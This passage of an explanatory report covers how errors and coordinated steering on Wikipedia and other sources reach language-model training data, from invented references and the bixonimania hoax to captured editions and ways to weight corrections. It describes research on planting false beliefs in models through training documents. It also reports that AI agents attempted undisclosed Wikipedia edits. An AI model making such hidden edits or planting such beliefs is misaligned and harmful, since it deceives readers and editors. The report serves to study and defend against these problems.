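For one word, this estimate reduces to the observed increase in the word's frequency divided by the increase expected if a model revised all the text. Suppose a word normally appears 100 times per million words and would appear 150 times if a model revised everything. If it now appears 100.5 times, the estimated share of revised text is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%.

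After subtracting the trend from before ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in certain categories of article. The estimate varied with the words they chose. It measures style, so it includes accurate sentences that editors had a model polish, and it doesn't measure how many false claims models have added. Brooks and colleagues (2024) ran software that detects machine-written text on roughly 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 and put the machine-written share at about 5%. The two estimates are compatible, since new articles are a small part of Wikipedia.

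### Wikipedia's rules on generated text

Wikipedia's editors have since restricted such text. In August 2025, they allowed administrators to delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual week of discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that on 20 March 2026 the English edition accepted a policy under which using language models "to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with some exceptions. Adair's (2026) *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reported that the previous rule covered only new articles written from scratch.

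Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate an article from another language edition. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that translators must know the other language well enough to verify the translation, and must check the original article's sources.

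The ban was still in force on 22 October 2026, when IBTimes UK published *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Each language edition makes its own rules, and the Ukrainian edition adopted a similar ban in May, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). Since 24 September, the English edition's visual editor has helped with enforcement by warning users who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot, though retyping the text would avoid the warning.

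These rules apply to what editors write, but much of the risk lies in the sources they cite. A newspaper article or scientific paper that repeats a model's mistake remains citable until somebody notices the error, and an editor who summarises it faithfully breaks no rule.

### References to papers that don't exist

The clearest measurement of model errors entering citable sources is of invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and one archive of journal articles. The study searched scholarly databases for each reference's title, then searched Google Scholar for any it had not found.

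Some real works are missing from every database, so a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before models were widely used as a baseline and attributed only the excess to models. By August 2025, that excess was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the fourth, a server for social science and law. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

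Most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, so readers can't avoid the problem by ignoring a handful of obviously bad papers. Moderators at one preprint server rejected a disproportionate share of the affected manuscripts, but an estimated 79% of the invented references still passed moderation. When the researchers compared 2,241 preprints from another server with their published journal versions, 85% of the invented references remained.

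The study probably undercounts invented references that have begun to circulate. The researchers accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself, so an invented one that other authors had copied could pass as genuine.

Invented references can also make the third step of the tracing procedure fail. A recent article may seem to cite its own source for the 1897 date, such as a paper on the county's museums, when no such paper exists. The investigator therefore has to open every source cited for the date.

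### Grokipedia in ChatGPT's citations

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. Grok, a language model, writes some of its articles, and others are adapted or copied from Wikipedia. In January 2026, the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest flagship model, more than a dozen questions, and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. Gizmodo reported the tests in *LLM Brainrot Is Here* and got similar citations when it asked its own questions.

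ChatGPT cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as Iran's political structures and the British historian Richard Evans, but not on topics where the site was known for promoting misleading information. OpenAI told the Guardian that its model draws on a broad range of public sources and shows which ones informed an answer.

These tests examined retrieval, so they don't show whether GPT-5.2 learned anything from the site during training. The nine citations also don't show how often it cites the site in ordinary use, because the Guardian chose the questions.

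A Grokipedia article adapted from Wikipedia counts as another copy when tracing a claim, so an answer that cites both sites may have only one origin. Visitors can suggest corrections to Grokipedia but can't edit its articles directly. If Grokipedia copied the Tarn Street page in early May, the historian's revert on Wikipedia would not necessarily change the copy.

### Documented loops and feared ones

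The invented disease bixonimania is the closest documented case of a planted claim passing through chatbots and into the scientific literature. It supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long at screens. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, published two blog posts and two preprints about it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the whole paper was made up.

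By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing bixonimania as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. Some of these answers responded to questions about eyelids that never mentioned the name. Futurism reports that the first such answers appeared within weeks of the preprints' upload. That is too fast for training, so the chatbots probably found the claim through retrieval.

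*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India later cited the preprints in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, and that their paper was retracted after the hoax came to light. The researchers evidently hadn't read the preprints carefully. A chatbot may have suggested the references, but they could equally have come from an ordinary search. The case therefore documents separate paths from the preprints to chatbots and to a journal, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's answer led to the journal citation.

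The older loop, from Wikipedia to the press and back, is fully documented, and in the MacMasters case the hoaxer personally described it. Zhao and colleagues provide strong statistical evidence that models' errors enter the scientific literature, though they can't tell which individual references a model invented. In the longer loop that people fear, a model's error enters a citable source, that source enters training data, and a later model repeats the error with retrieval off. Each step is plausible, but none of these studies traces a single claim through the whole loop.

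The invented disease bixonimania would be a good test case, since the name had no earlier use and its first publication has a known date. An investigator could turn retrieval off and ask open-weight models from before and after early 2024 about the disease. But news reports about the hoax now outnumber the original posts and preprints, so a recent model that recognises the name may well have learned that the disease is fake.

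## Telling legitimate corrections from coordinated steering

A model that gives 1897 as the founding year of the Tarn Street Museum may have learned the date from a volunteer's correction or from a marketing firm's campaign. The model's answer is the same either way, so an investigator has to look at the edit history. Documented campaigns show what evidence false edits and organised edits leave, and how long people can take to act on it.

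### The capture of Croatian Wikipedia

From at least 2011 until 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition of Wikipedia and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023) used 15 interviews to reconstruct how this happened. The interviewees were editors and others who knew the Croatian or Serbian editions or worked across many language editions.

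The clearest example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, a Croatian fascist movement, during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave historians' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as much lower figures from known denialists. Checking that each figure had a citation would probably not have revealed the problem.

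When other editors objected, the administrators reverted their edits, or blocked or banned them. According to the interviews, the group agreed on its positions in private chats on Discord and Telegram, then presented them on Wikipedia as a consensus. One administrator installed two allies as checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and help catch people who run several. An interviewee said that one of them later fabricated this data. The Record reports that an administrator called Kubura used sockpuppets, extra accounts that pose as different people, to manipulate discussions and staff elections.

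In *Croatian Wikipedia*, Smallbones (2021) writes that editors had complained about the problem since about 2007 and that news stories went back to 2010. Kubura was not banned from all Wikimedia projects until November 2020, and the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's report in June 2021. For most of a decade, any model trained on Croatian Wikipedia was trained on the captured version. Its pages may have shown few disputes, because the administrators had driven out many of the people who would have challenged the content.

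Serbian Wikipedia, which is similar in size and age to the Croatian edition, largely avoided capture in the same period. Kharazian and colleagues identify three conditions that left the Croatian edition exposed: it had an audience worth reaching, its circle of administrators was closed, and it relied on personal ties instead of formal rules. The Serbian edition shared only the first. One of its founders recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who edited for a month. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on people's memories, and two editions are too few to show which condition mattered most.

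On 30 March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned at least six of the Serbian Wikipedia's most active editors, some of them administrators. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the foundation gave no public explanation. The press mostly described the six as ultranationalists. An anonymous, experienced Serbian editor said that they had no apparent connection to each other and included supporters and opponents of the government, as well as people with little interest in politics. Until the foundation publishes its reasons, the bans alone are weak evidence that these six ran a campaign.

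### A Russian copy edited to comply with the law

Ruwiki began in June 2023 as a copy of Russian Wikipedia. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, previously directed Wikimedia's Russian chapter and speaks openly about Ruwiki's purpose. "Ruwiki is a Russian organisation, and Russia has its own laws," he told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024), an independent Russian newspaper published in exile. The newspaper reports that Ruwiki removes criticism of the government, reports of torture in prisons and references to people the state has labelled "foreign agents".

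Because the original articles are still on Wikipedia, researchers can see what Ruwiki's editors changed. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.9 million pairs of pages. Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 of them, or 1.75%, but those pages drew 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views. Wikipedia's editors reverted changes to those pages almost twice as often as on pages Ruwiki's editors hadn't changed.

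About 44% of the changes the researchers classified concerned the war in Ukraine. Ruwiki's editors assigned occupied towns to Russia, replaced words such as "invasion" and altered descriptions of sanctions. They removed 1,412 pages from a category for people under sanctions over the conflict. They often added Russian government websites as sources and deleted Ukrainian ones. Another 46% fell into groups consisting mostly of changes to tags, templates and other metadata, so even an openly political project produces many edits that look like routine maintenance. These shares are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o mini to summarise and sort the changes and to check the sorting.

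The timing of edits also differed. Ruwiki's editors made 53% of their edits on weekdays between 8:00 and 17:00 UTC, about 27% of the week, compared with 40% on Russian Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest that paid staff may explain the difference, but so might the wider spread of Wikipedia's editors across time zones.

The study missed any articles that Ruwiki's editors wrote from scratch. It also describes an openly organised project, so it is better evidence of what a steering campaign changes than of how well anyone could detect a secret one. Ruwiki's text could reach models outside Russia, since a crawl may collect its pages along with Wikipedia's.

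### Estonian birthplaces

In December 2025, an account called Gigman changed the birthplaces of hundreds of people on English Wikipedia from Estonia to the Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic. Kaja Kallas, Estonia's former prime minister, was the first. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in Le Monde, says the Estonian journalist Ronald Liive found more than 600 such changes. Inbox.lv's *A Rinkevics was born in the USSR!* puts the number at nearly 600 and says one session lasted more than 21 hours. The account's owner called the edits a "correction". Latvian radio journalists found similar changes to biographies of Latvians, including President Edgars Rinkēvičs.

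EUvsDisinfo makes a much broader accusation. It blames coordinated, Kremlin-aligned editors and says that administrators at times locked Kallas's page while it contained those editors' wording. EUvsDisinfo is a partisan source, run by the European Union's diplomatic service, which Kallas now heads. Its article identifies no accounts and gives no evidence that any were connected. There is better evidence that one account made hundreds of changes in one direction, but nobody has shown who controlled it or whether it acted with others.

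Whether the edits were errors is also debatable. Soviet authorities governed Estonia for most of the years from 1940 to 1991, but Estonia and the EU regard this as an illegal occupation during which Estonia remained a state. Good sources support both "Estonian SSR", which reflects who governed the birthplace, and "Estonia", the country it legally belonged to. Either way, changing hundreds of pages without first seeking agreement is a poor way to settle the matter.

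### Paid editing

Companies and individuals also pay people to improve their pages. Wikimedia's terms of use allow this if the editor discloses who is paying. In August 2015, the Wikimedia Foundation announced that English Wikipedia's editors had blocked 381 accounts for undisclosed paid editing and deleted 210 articles. The people behind the accounts looked for businesses and artists whose draft articles reviewers had rejected. They offered to publish the articles for a fee, then asked for more money to protect them. Editors uncovered the scheme by following one suspicious account to others that behaved the same way.

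There is less evidence about editors paid by a state. Gruznov, a member of the Russian Wikipedia community, told Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) that Russian agencies had hired people to edit pages about the war. Gruznov's evidence was that many pro-Kremlin authors had appeared within weeks, with new accounts but obvious experience. Hired editors would explain this, but so would old editors returning under new names. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2024 interview study of experienced English Wikipedia editors that found no evidence of a state-sponsored operation there, although the editors reported disruptive edits from accounts on both sides. That study doesn't refute Gruznov's allegation, because it covers a different language edition.

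### Six signals, in order

An investigator who suspects steering can ask six questions. The first three are about the edit's content, and starting with them makes it harder to reject a good edit because of who made it.

1. Does the cited source support the claim?
2. Is the source independent?
3. What did the editor remove?
4. Do the accounts share timing, pages and wording?
5. Does the slant run one way across many pages?
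6. Did uninvolved editors accept the change?

The investigator checks whether the source supports an edit by finding the relevant sentence in the source. If the council minutes record that a collection went on display in 1897, they support "opened in 1897" but not "founded in 1897". An edit that fails this check needs correcting, whether or not anyone organised it.

The test for independent origins shows whether a source copied Wikipedia or another source. The investigator should also ask whether the source has a stake in the claim. The museum's own brochure is good evidence of its opening hours but poor evidence that it is the oldest museum in the county.

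Deletions are easier to miss than additions because the finished page doesn't show what is gone, but they are easy to verify because the page history contains the old text. For example, The Insider relays a claim by Ashley Rindsberg, editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, that 40 editors coordinated to rewrite articles about the Arab-Israeli conflict. Among other changes, they allegedly removed a paragraph about the Hamas charter from the page on Hamas. Rindsberg is a committed critic of these editors, so the accusation is partisan. Anyone can check whether the paragraph was removed and by whom, but the claim that 40 people worked together needs separate evidence.

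Shared editing habits mean little without a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm's six accounts have each edited 50 pages, and that any two of them have 30 pages in common. The investigator needs to compare that overlap with the overlap among other people who edit pages about the county's museums. If pairs of these volunteers typically share 25 pages, the accounts' overlap reflects a common interest, but if they typically share three, it needs explaining. Identical unusual phrases added within a day or two are stronger evidence of coordination, though two strangers may have copied the same press release. The accounts may also be run by AI agents rather than people. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI's agents attempted undisclosed edits.

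An investigator needs many edits to tell whether they consistently favor one museum. The investigator lists every edit by the six accounts that makes any museum look better or worse, hides the account names and asks someone else to mark whether each one helps or hurts the museum. If 38 of 40 edits help Tarn Street or hurt its rivals, the people behind the accounts are probably trying to favor it. But the pages may have been slanted against Tarn Street to begin with, in which case honest repairs would also mostly favor it.

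Acceptance by uninvolved editors is good evidence that a change is legitimate when they have discussed it or rewritten the passage and kept the claim. Silence on a page with few visitors isn't acceptance. On Croatian Wikipedia, acceptance would have been misleading, because the administrators had removed the people who disagreed. Comparing the Jasenovac article with other language editions would have exposed the problem. But a difference alone doesn't show manipulation, since editions also differ without any campaign. Kharazian and colleagues cite a comparison of articles on the Srebrenica massacre in which the Dutch article focused on the fall of the town and the English one on the killings that followed.

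### What the detection tools measure

Software can help with some of these questions, but none of the tools below was built to detect coordination.

*Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained to predict whether a website is reliable from how Wikipedia editors treat it. The classifier uses 52 features, such as how long links to a site stay in articles and who removes them, and does not use the text. The reliability labels came from English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources as of March 2023. On English articles about climate change, the classifier identified 83% of the unreliable sites and 80% of the reliable ones. The average macro-F1 was about 0.80 in the largest language editions and 0.65 in medium-sized ones, and results varied in small editions.

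The researchers left out sites on which editors had reached no consensus, so these figures exclude the hardest cases. The features also depend on the editors' judgement being sound. How long a site remained in articles was one of the best predictors of reliability, so in a captured edition, a biased site that the administrators protected could stay for years and score well.

Revert-risk models estimate how likely editors are to undo an edit. Wikimedia has built one that relies on features such as the number of references added or removed, and another that also analyzes the text and covers 47 languages. Both are trained on past reverts, so they predict how editors will react rather than whether the edit is true. They may give a firm's polished, well-sourced paragraph a much lower score than a newcomer's clumsy but accurate correction.

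Judging neutrality is harder to automate. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on passages that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as biased, mixed with the editors' neutral rewrites. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Supplying Wikipedia's neutrality policy or worked examples made no significant difference. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral Medium called too many neutral.

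Those models, which also included an early 2024 version of GPT-4, are several generations old, so 64% is a poor estimate of what a current model would score. A better score wouldn't show that a model can detect a campaign, because the test covers loaded wording within a passage. The animal welfare volunteers or a competent marketing firm can write about carefully chosen facts in neutral language.

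When asked to rewrite biased passages, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes that the editors hadn't. Paid raters more often judged its versions more neutral than the editors' versions. A developer who uses a model to neutralise training text should therefore expect some unrequested changes, and readers' approval doesn't mean the facts have stayed the same.

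### Why most flags can be false

If coordinated edits are rare, even an accurate detector will flag more innocent edits than coordinated ones. Suppose that 100 of a hypothetical 10,000 edits are coordinated, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 90 coordinated edits and 495 innocent ones, so about 85% of its flags are false.

The general formula is:

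share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

If 1% of edits are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of other edits, about 15% of the edits it flags are coordinated.

The table shows how the outcome changes if one thing about the example is different.

| Case, per 10,000 edits | Coordinated edits flagged | Other edits flagged | False share of flags |
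|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| A second, independent detector must agree | 81 | 25 | 23% |
| A stricter threshold catches 40% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 2,000 of the edits are coordinated | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |

The figures in the second row are optimistic because two detectors are rarely independent. If both look for accounts that edit the same pages, they will flag the same group of museum enthusiasts, and requiring them to agree will help very little. Combining a detector of shared wording with a check of what the accounts deleted would come closer to the figures in the table.

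The third row resembles the compromise behind the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG. According to the bot's documentation, its operators limit false positives to 0.1% and accept that it then catches only about 40% of vandalism. Coordinated steering is harder to recognise than vandalism, so a detector for it may not match those rates.

The last row is a reason to check pages where steering is more likely. The same detector is far more useful on pages about a company that has already hired undisclosed editors than on a random sample of encyclopedia pages.

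In the original example, a developer who deleted all 585 flagged edits would remove 90 coordinated edits and 495 others, some of them corrections, and would still miss ten coordinated edits. Reviewing the flagged edits at five minutes each would take about 49 hours. Reviewers might also keep many of the 90 coordinated edits, since coordinated edits can be true.

### True edits made for a cause

Brazilek and colleagues studied animal welfare edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians. The group is a difficult case because its edits appear to be accurate. The edits' effect on language models is uncertain, but the dispute over whether such editing is legitimate doesn't depend on how well it works.

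Some people argue that edits should be judged only by their content. If a supermarket broke a promise about eggs and a good newspaper reported it, readers are better off with that fact on the page, whoever added it. Every volunteer has some reason to edit, and nobody can reliably read motives from an edit history. Judging edits by who made them can also be abused. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's report, the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia deflected legitimate concerns partly by discrediting the people who raised them.

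Others argue that selection and organisation matter too. Wikipedia's neutrality policy covers how much space each subject gets, as well as whether each sentence is true. A volunteer who adds a welfare section to 115 pages has chosen them to serve the cause, and the companies the volunteer missed may look better than they deserve. Organisation also distorts discussions, because Wikipedia's editors treat agreement among several people as a sign that an edit is sound. Six members of one group who agree may be repeating a single judgement.

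Both sides cite Wikipedia's rule against meatpuppetry, which prohibits recruiting people "in order to influence decisions on Wikipedia". Critics think this covers an organisation that trains volunteers to advance its cause. Defenders reply that the rule concerns people who arrive to outnumber the other side in a dispute, and that Wikipedia welcomes groups of editors who share an interest.

The rule's text supports the defenders on the narrow point, because it begins with disputes that attract new editors. Adding a sourced paragraph to a page where nobody has objected is hard to describe as influencing a decision. That description would fit better if an editor proposed deleting the paragraph and the group's members defended it without mentioning their connection. Page histories and discussion pages would show whether that has happened.

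A single sentence is better judged by its content than by who wrote it, because deleting a true and relevant statement makes the page worse even if an activist added it. Imbalance across many pages needs a different test. Editors can take a random sample of supermarket pages, including some that the group never edited, and check whether each covers animal welfare in proportion to its coverage in independent sources. The remedy is to add any comparable failures that the unedited pages leave out and to shorten any minor complaint that takes up half of an edited page.

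Experts and patients organise corrections too. One person Kharazian and colleagues interviewed led a volunteer project to remove climate change denial from many language editions of Wikipedia. Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, has worked with Wikipedia's medical editors since 2014. A patients' association might find that the page on a rare disease gives a survival rate from the 1990s, and 12 of its members might replace the figure in six languages over one weekend, all citing the same recent review.

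The association members' accounts share timing, pages and wording, and every edit makes the outlook for patients seem better. A detector would be right to flag the edits as coordinated, but they would still be corrections. They also fit the definition of coordinated steering, since the members organised to change what readers believe. The label is therefore a reason to check a group of edits more carefully, but not a reason to reject them. If the same members later promoted a treatment from a company that funds the association, their earlier accuracy wouldn't make the new claims true.

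### What public data can settle and what needs a judge

Any developer can access much of the evidence. Wikipedia's page histories show when an edit was made, which account made it, what it replaced and how long it lasted. A program can use these histories to measure how much accounts' edits overlap, list the websites that a group of editors added or removed, and compare the group's record with that of other people who edit the same subject. It can also find pages where one language edition contradicts several others. If a cited page is online, a language model can do a first check of whether it contains the claim.

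Public data usually can't show who is behind an account. Only checkusers and some Wikimedia staff can see IP addresses, and even their findings depend on the honesty of the people who report them, as the Croatian case showed. Payments and private chats leave no direct trace on Wikipedia. A developer can therefore say that six accounts behave alike, but should not say that one firm controls them unless somebody confesses, leaks a contract or publishes technical evidence.

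A person who knows the subject has to decide whether a source is being quoted fairly, whether a controversy deserves two sentences or ten, and whether a Soviet-era birthplace should be listed by the government of the time or by the state's legal status. Software can collect the evidence for each decision, but the errors of the neutrality models are a reason not to let it decide alone. The person judging should read the disputed passages without the account names before looking at evidence about whether the accounts are coordinated.

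Few people are qualified to tell legitimate corrections from coordinated steering, especially outside the largest languages. To assess Croatian Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation hired a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian with decades of experience analysing organised disinformation. The expert began work in February 2021, and the report on this one edition appeared in June.

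## Deciding what to train on and getting corrections through

After someone has judged the edit to the Tarn Street page, the developer still has to decide which text the next model will train on. The newest revision includes every correction made so far, but also any damage that nobody has noticed yet and whichever side of an edit war was on the page at the time. The alternatives offer some protection against these problems but are less up to date, often by more than they seem.

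### What a holding period costs

A developer can wait to accept a new wording until it has stood for a set time, such as 30 days. In this example with invented numbers, an encyclopedia receives 1,000 damaging edits and 200 corrections of old errors every 30 days. Of the damaging edits, 900 last an hour, 80 last three days and 20 last 90 days. The table shows how many wrong passages an average snapshot would contain under each rule.

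| Wrong passages in the snapshot | Newest text | Text that has stood for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that lasts an hour | 1 | 0 |
| Damage that lasts three days | 8 | 0 |
| Damage that lasts 90 days | 60 | 60 |
| Old errors corrected in the past 30 days | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 69 | 260 |

The hold keeps out 98% of the damaging edits, but the snapshot contains almost four times as many wrong passages because every true correction arrives 30 days late. Excluding all 980 short-lived damaging edits removes only about nine wrong passages, since such damage is rarely on a page when the page is copied. The 90-day damage is equally common under both rules, because the hold delays its removal by as long as it delays its arrival.

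With these numbers, the hold would be worthwhile only if editors made fewer than about nine corrections a month, or if people timed their damage to snapshots. A developer might still choose it, since an insult in a biography can do more harm than an outdated figure. A sensible compromise is to accept a change at once when a trusted editor restores an earlier wording, and to hold everything else. Carlini and colleagues proposed a holding period for snapshots with a similar exception. Under this compromise, a new correction, such as a founding year taken from newly found council minutes, would still have to wait.

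Treating a passage's age as a sign of quality is riskier than a fixed hold, because it protects old errors indefinitely. A hoax article about Alan MacMasters, a fictional inventor of the toaster, was on Wikipedia for ten years, so an age-based rule would have rated it above almost any recent correction.

Human review can replace the waiting period. On German Wikipedia, which has used flagged revisions since 2008, a change by a new or anonymous editor stays hidden from most readers until an experienced editor approves it. A developer could train on the newest approved revision of each page. But reviewers check mainly for obvious vandalism, so they would reject 1066 as the museum's founding year but probably approve 1897. Corrections from newcomers also wait in the same queue as vandalism. On an edition like Croatian Wikipedia during its capture, the reviewers might have been the people manipulating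 the articles. English Wikipedia uses this kind of review on only a small number of pages.

### Keeping both versions or reducing their weight

Training on both the original and corrected versions, each with its date, would avoid having to choose between them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested whether models can use this kind of labeling, with 59 passages of EU law that the EU had later corrected. Five models saw the original and corrected passages side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and four of them usually picked whichever passage came second. With a date on each passage and a label identifying the correction, those four chose the corrected passage 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time.

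Gracia tested labels in the prompt but not in training text, so this result supports giving dated versions to an assistant through retrieval. The labels also made the task easy, since an official correction to a law takes precedence over the original, while a newer year on the museum's page has no such authority.

Developers can also keep a disputed passage but give it less weight. This limits what the model learns from a dispute that may be settled differently next month, but it can favor the wrong version. In the earlier example of one corrected page against 12 old copies, the correction made up 9% of the exposure. If the developer halved the weight of the disputed Wikipedia page and left the copies alone, that share would fall to 5%. The rule is also easy to abuse, because anyone could weaken a true claim by starting a dispute about it.

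### Requiring agreement among sources

A developer could require several independent sources to agree before accepting a claim. This works well for famous facts, but many true claims about obscure subjects, such as a small museum, have only one good source. A new correction also has only one source at first, even when it is right.

A less rigid version of this rule is to score sources by their accuracy. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google described the best-known method in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They wanted to measure web pages' reliability without depending on their popularity. They used software to extract facts from pages in a standard form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", and then repeated two steps until the results settled.

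1. Estimate which value of each fact is true, giving more weight to accurate sources.
2. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the average probability that its facts are true.

Much of the work went into separating errors on a page from errors made by the extraction software, which were far more common. The full system used 2.8 billion extracted facts to score 119 million pages.

In the simplest version of the model, a source with accuracy *A* gives the true value with probability *A*, and any one of *n* possible false values with probability (1 − *A*) ÷ *n*. Each source therefore multiplies the odds in favour of its value, compared with a rival value, by:

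*A* × *n* ÷ (1 − *A*)

With an accuracy of 0.8, which Dong and colleagues used as a starting value, and ten plausible wrong years, each source multiplies the odds of the year it gives by 40. Suppose twelve pages give 1897, all tracing back to one edit, and three newspapers give 1911 from their own reporting. Counting every page gives odds of 40⁹, or about 260 trillion to one, in favour of 1897, while counting each origin once gives odds of 1,600 to one in favour of 1911. If every page is counted, the second step would then make the error worse by raising the scores of the pages that copied it and lowering those of the newspapers.

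Dong and colleagues acknowledged that detecting copying among billions of web sources was still unsolved. Their method is reasonable for finding sites that are often wrong. It is much less reliable for settling a single date, because an accurate site can still contain one wrong date. They also designed it to assess web sources, not to set weights in a training mixture.

### Why corrections are harder to deliver than claims

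A correction has to appear in the training text and outweigh the false claim, which only has to appear there. Deleting the claim from a page adds nothing to the training text that could outweigh the remaining copies. Suppose an editor removes the museum's founding year because no source supports it, while 12 old copies of the page remain on other websites. The next model's expected exposure to the unsupported year falls from 7.3 to 6.6. Replacing the year with a better one would at least give the model an alternative to learn.

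Even official corrections often fail to reach training data. The EU corrects a law by publishing a corrigendum, a separate notice with the right wording, and leaves the original publication unchanged. Gracia looked for 2,082 passages that the EU had corrected in EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law used for training, and found 1,989 (95.5%) in their erroneous form. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 changed something serious, such as a figure, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. For example, the French version of one directive originally required employers to keep records for at least one year, and the correction made it two.

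When Gracia asked the five models about the 59 corrected passages without showing them any documents, 57% of the answers matched neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the answers that matched one, 45% gave the erroneous version, which is close to what guessing would produce. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know." The study doesn't show that the uncorrected datasets caused these errors. In a separate test, a model trained on legal text that included EurlexResources was no more likely than its base model to prefer the erroneous wording.

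### What models learn from a denial

Experiments suggest that labelling a false claim as false in the training text does little to stop models from learning it as true. Mayne and colleagues named this effect negation neglect in 2026. In one example, models trained on about 10,000 documents came to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, although clear warnings at the start and end of the documents said the story was false.

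In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) compared marked and unmarked documents using Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. For the two largest sets, Penman mixed the planted documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, trained the model for 656 steps and repeatedly asked it five questions about the claim. Each of the other subjects had its own training run of 20 steps. The table shows the share of answers that treated the claim as false. The last column covers Penman's remedy, Goggles.

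| Subject of the documents | No warnings | Warnings | Goggles, no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic win | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The warnings made almost no difference except for the dentist, where the model did worse with them. However, the dentist result without warnings varied widely between runs. The same model readily follows such a warning when the document is in its prompt.

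Slocum and colleagues found that a more detailed warning, which identified the false parts of a document, also had little or no effect on belief in plausible claims. One format did work. They trained a model on chats that opened with an instruction that gave the false facts, labelled them as false and asked the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the facts. In an informal experiment described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a plain denial, but believed a document less if it named a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert's rebuttal. The post gives no figures, so this finding needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

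Goggles is a set of small networks that change the training instead of the text. They adjust each update to the model's weights so that the model learns a document's content as fiction. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error. But Penman tested it only on small add-ons to one model, each kind of label needed about 190 hours of processor time, and it stopped working at lower learning rates. A developer would also have to know which documents are false. It would be a poor fit for the Tarn Street page, where only one year is wrong.

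All these experiments used documents that assert a falsehood at length and deny it briefly. A Wikipedia page that gives 1911 throughout and mentions 1897 once as a common mistake is very different, and a model may learn the right year from it. Still, the safest approach for a training set is for every page where the year matters to state directly that the museum dates from 1911. A separate sentence can explain the error for human readers who want to know about it.

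A correction should cover the whole claim, not just the detail that is easiest to check. Tian and Rizoiu (*Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026) studied Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages that varied the number and the wording separately. The models asserted arson arrests in 58% of their answers when the passages gave the right number but still described "arrests for arson", and in none when the passages gave the inflated number but described the charges correctly. An editor who fixes the museum's founding year should therefore also look for phrases that depend on the old year, such as "the county's oldest museum".

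### Retracted science

Scientific retractions are the best-studied test of whether corrections get through, because a journal publicly withdraws a specific paper on a known date. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia. About 72% needed repair because editors had added them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, so a 30-day hold would do almost nothing to keep them out of a training set.

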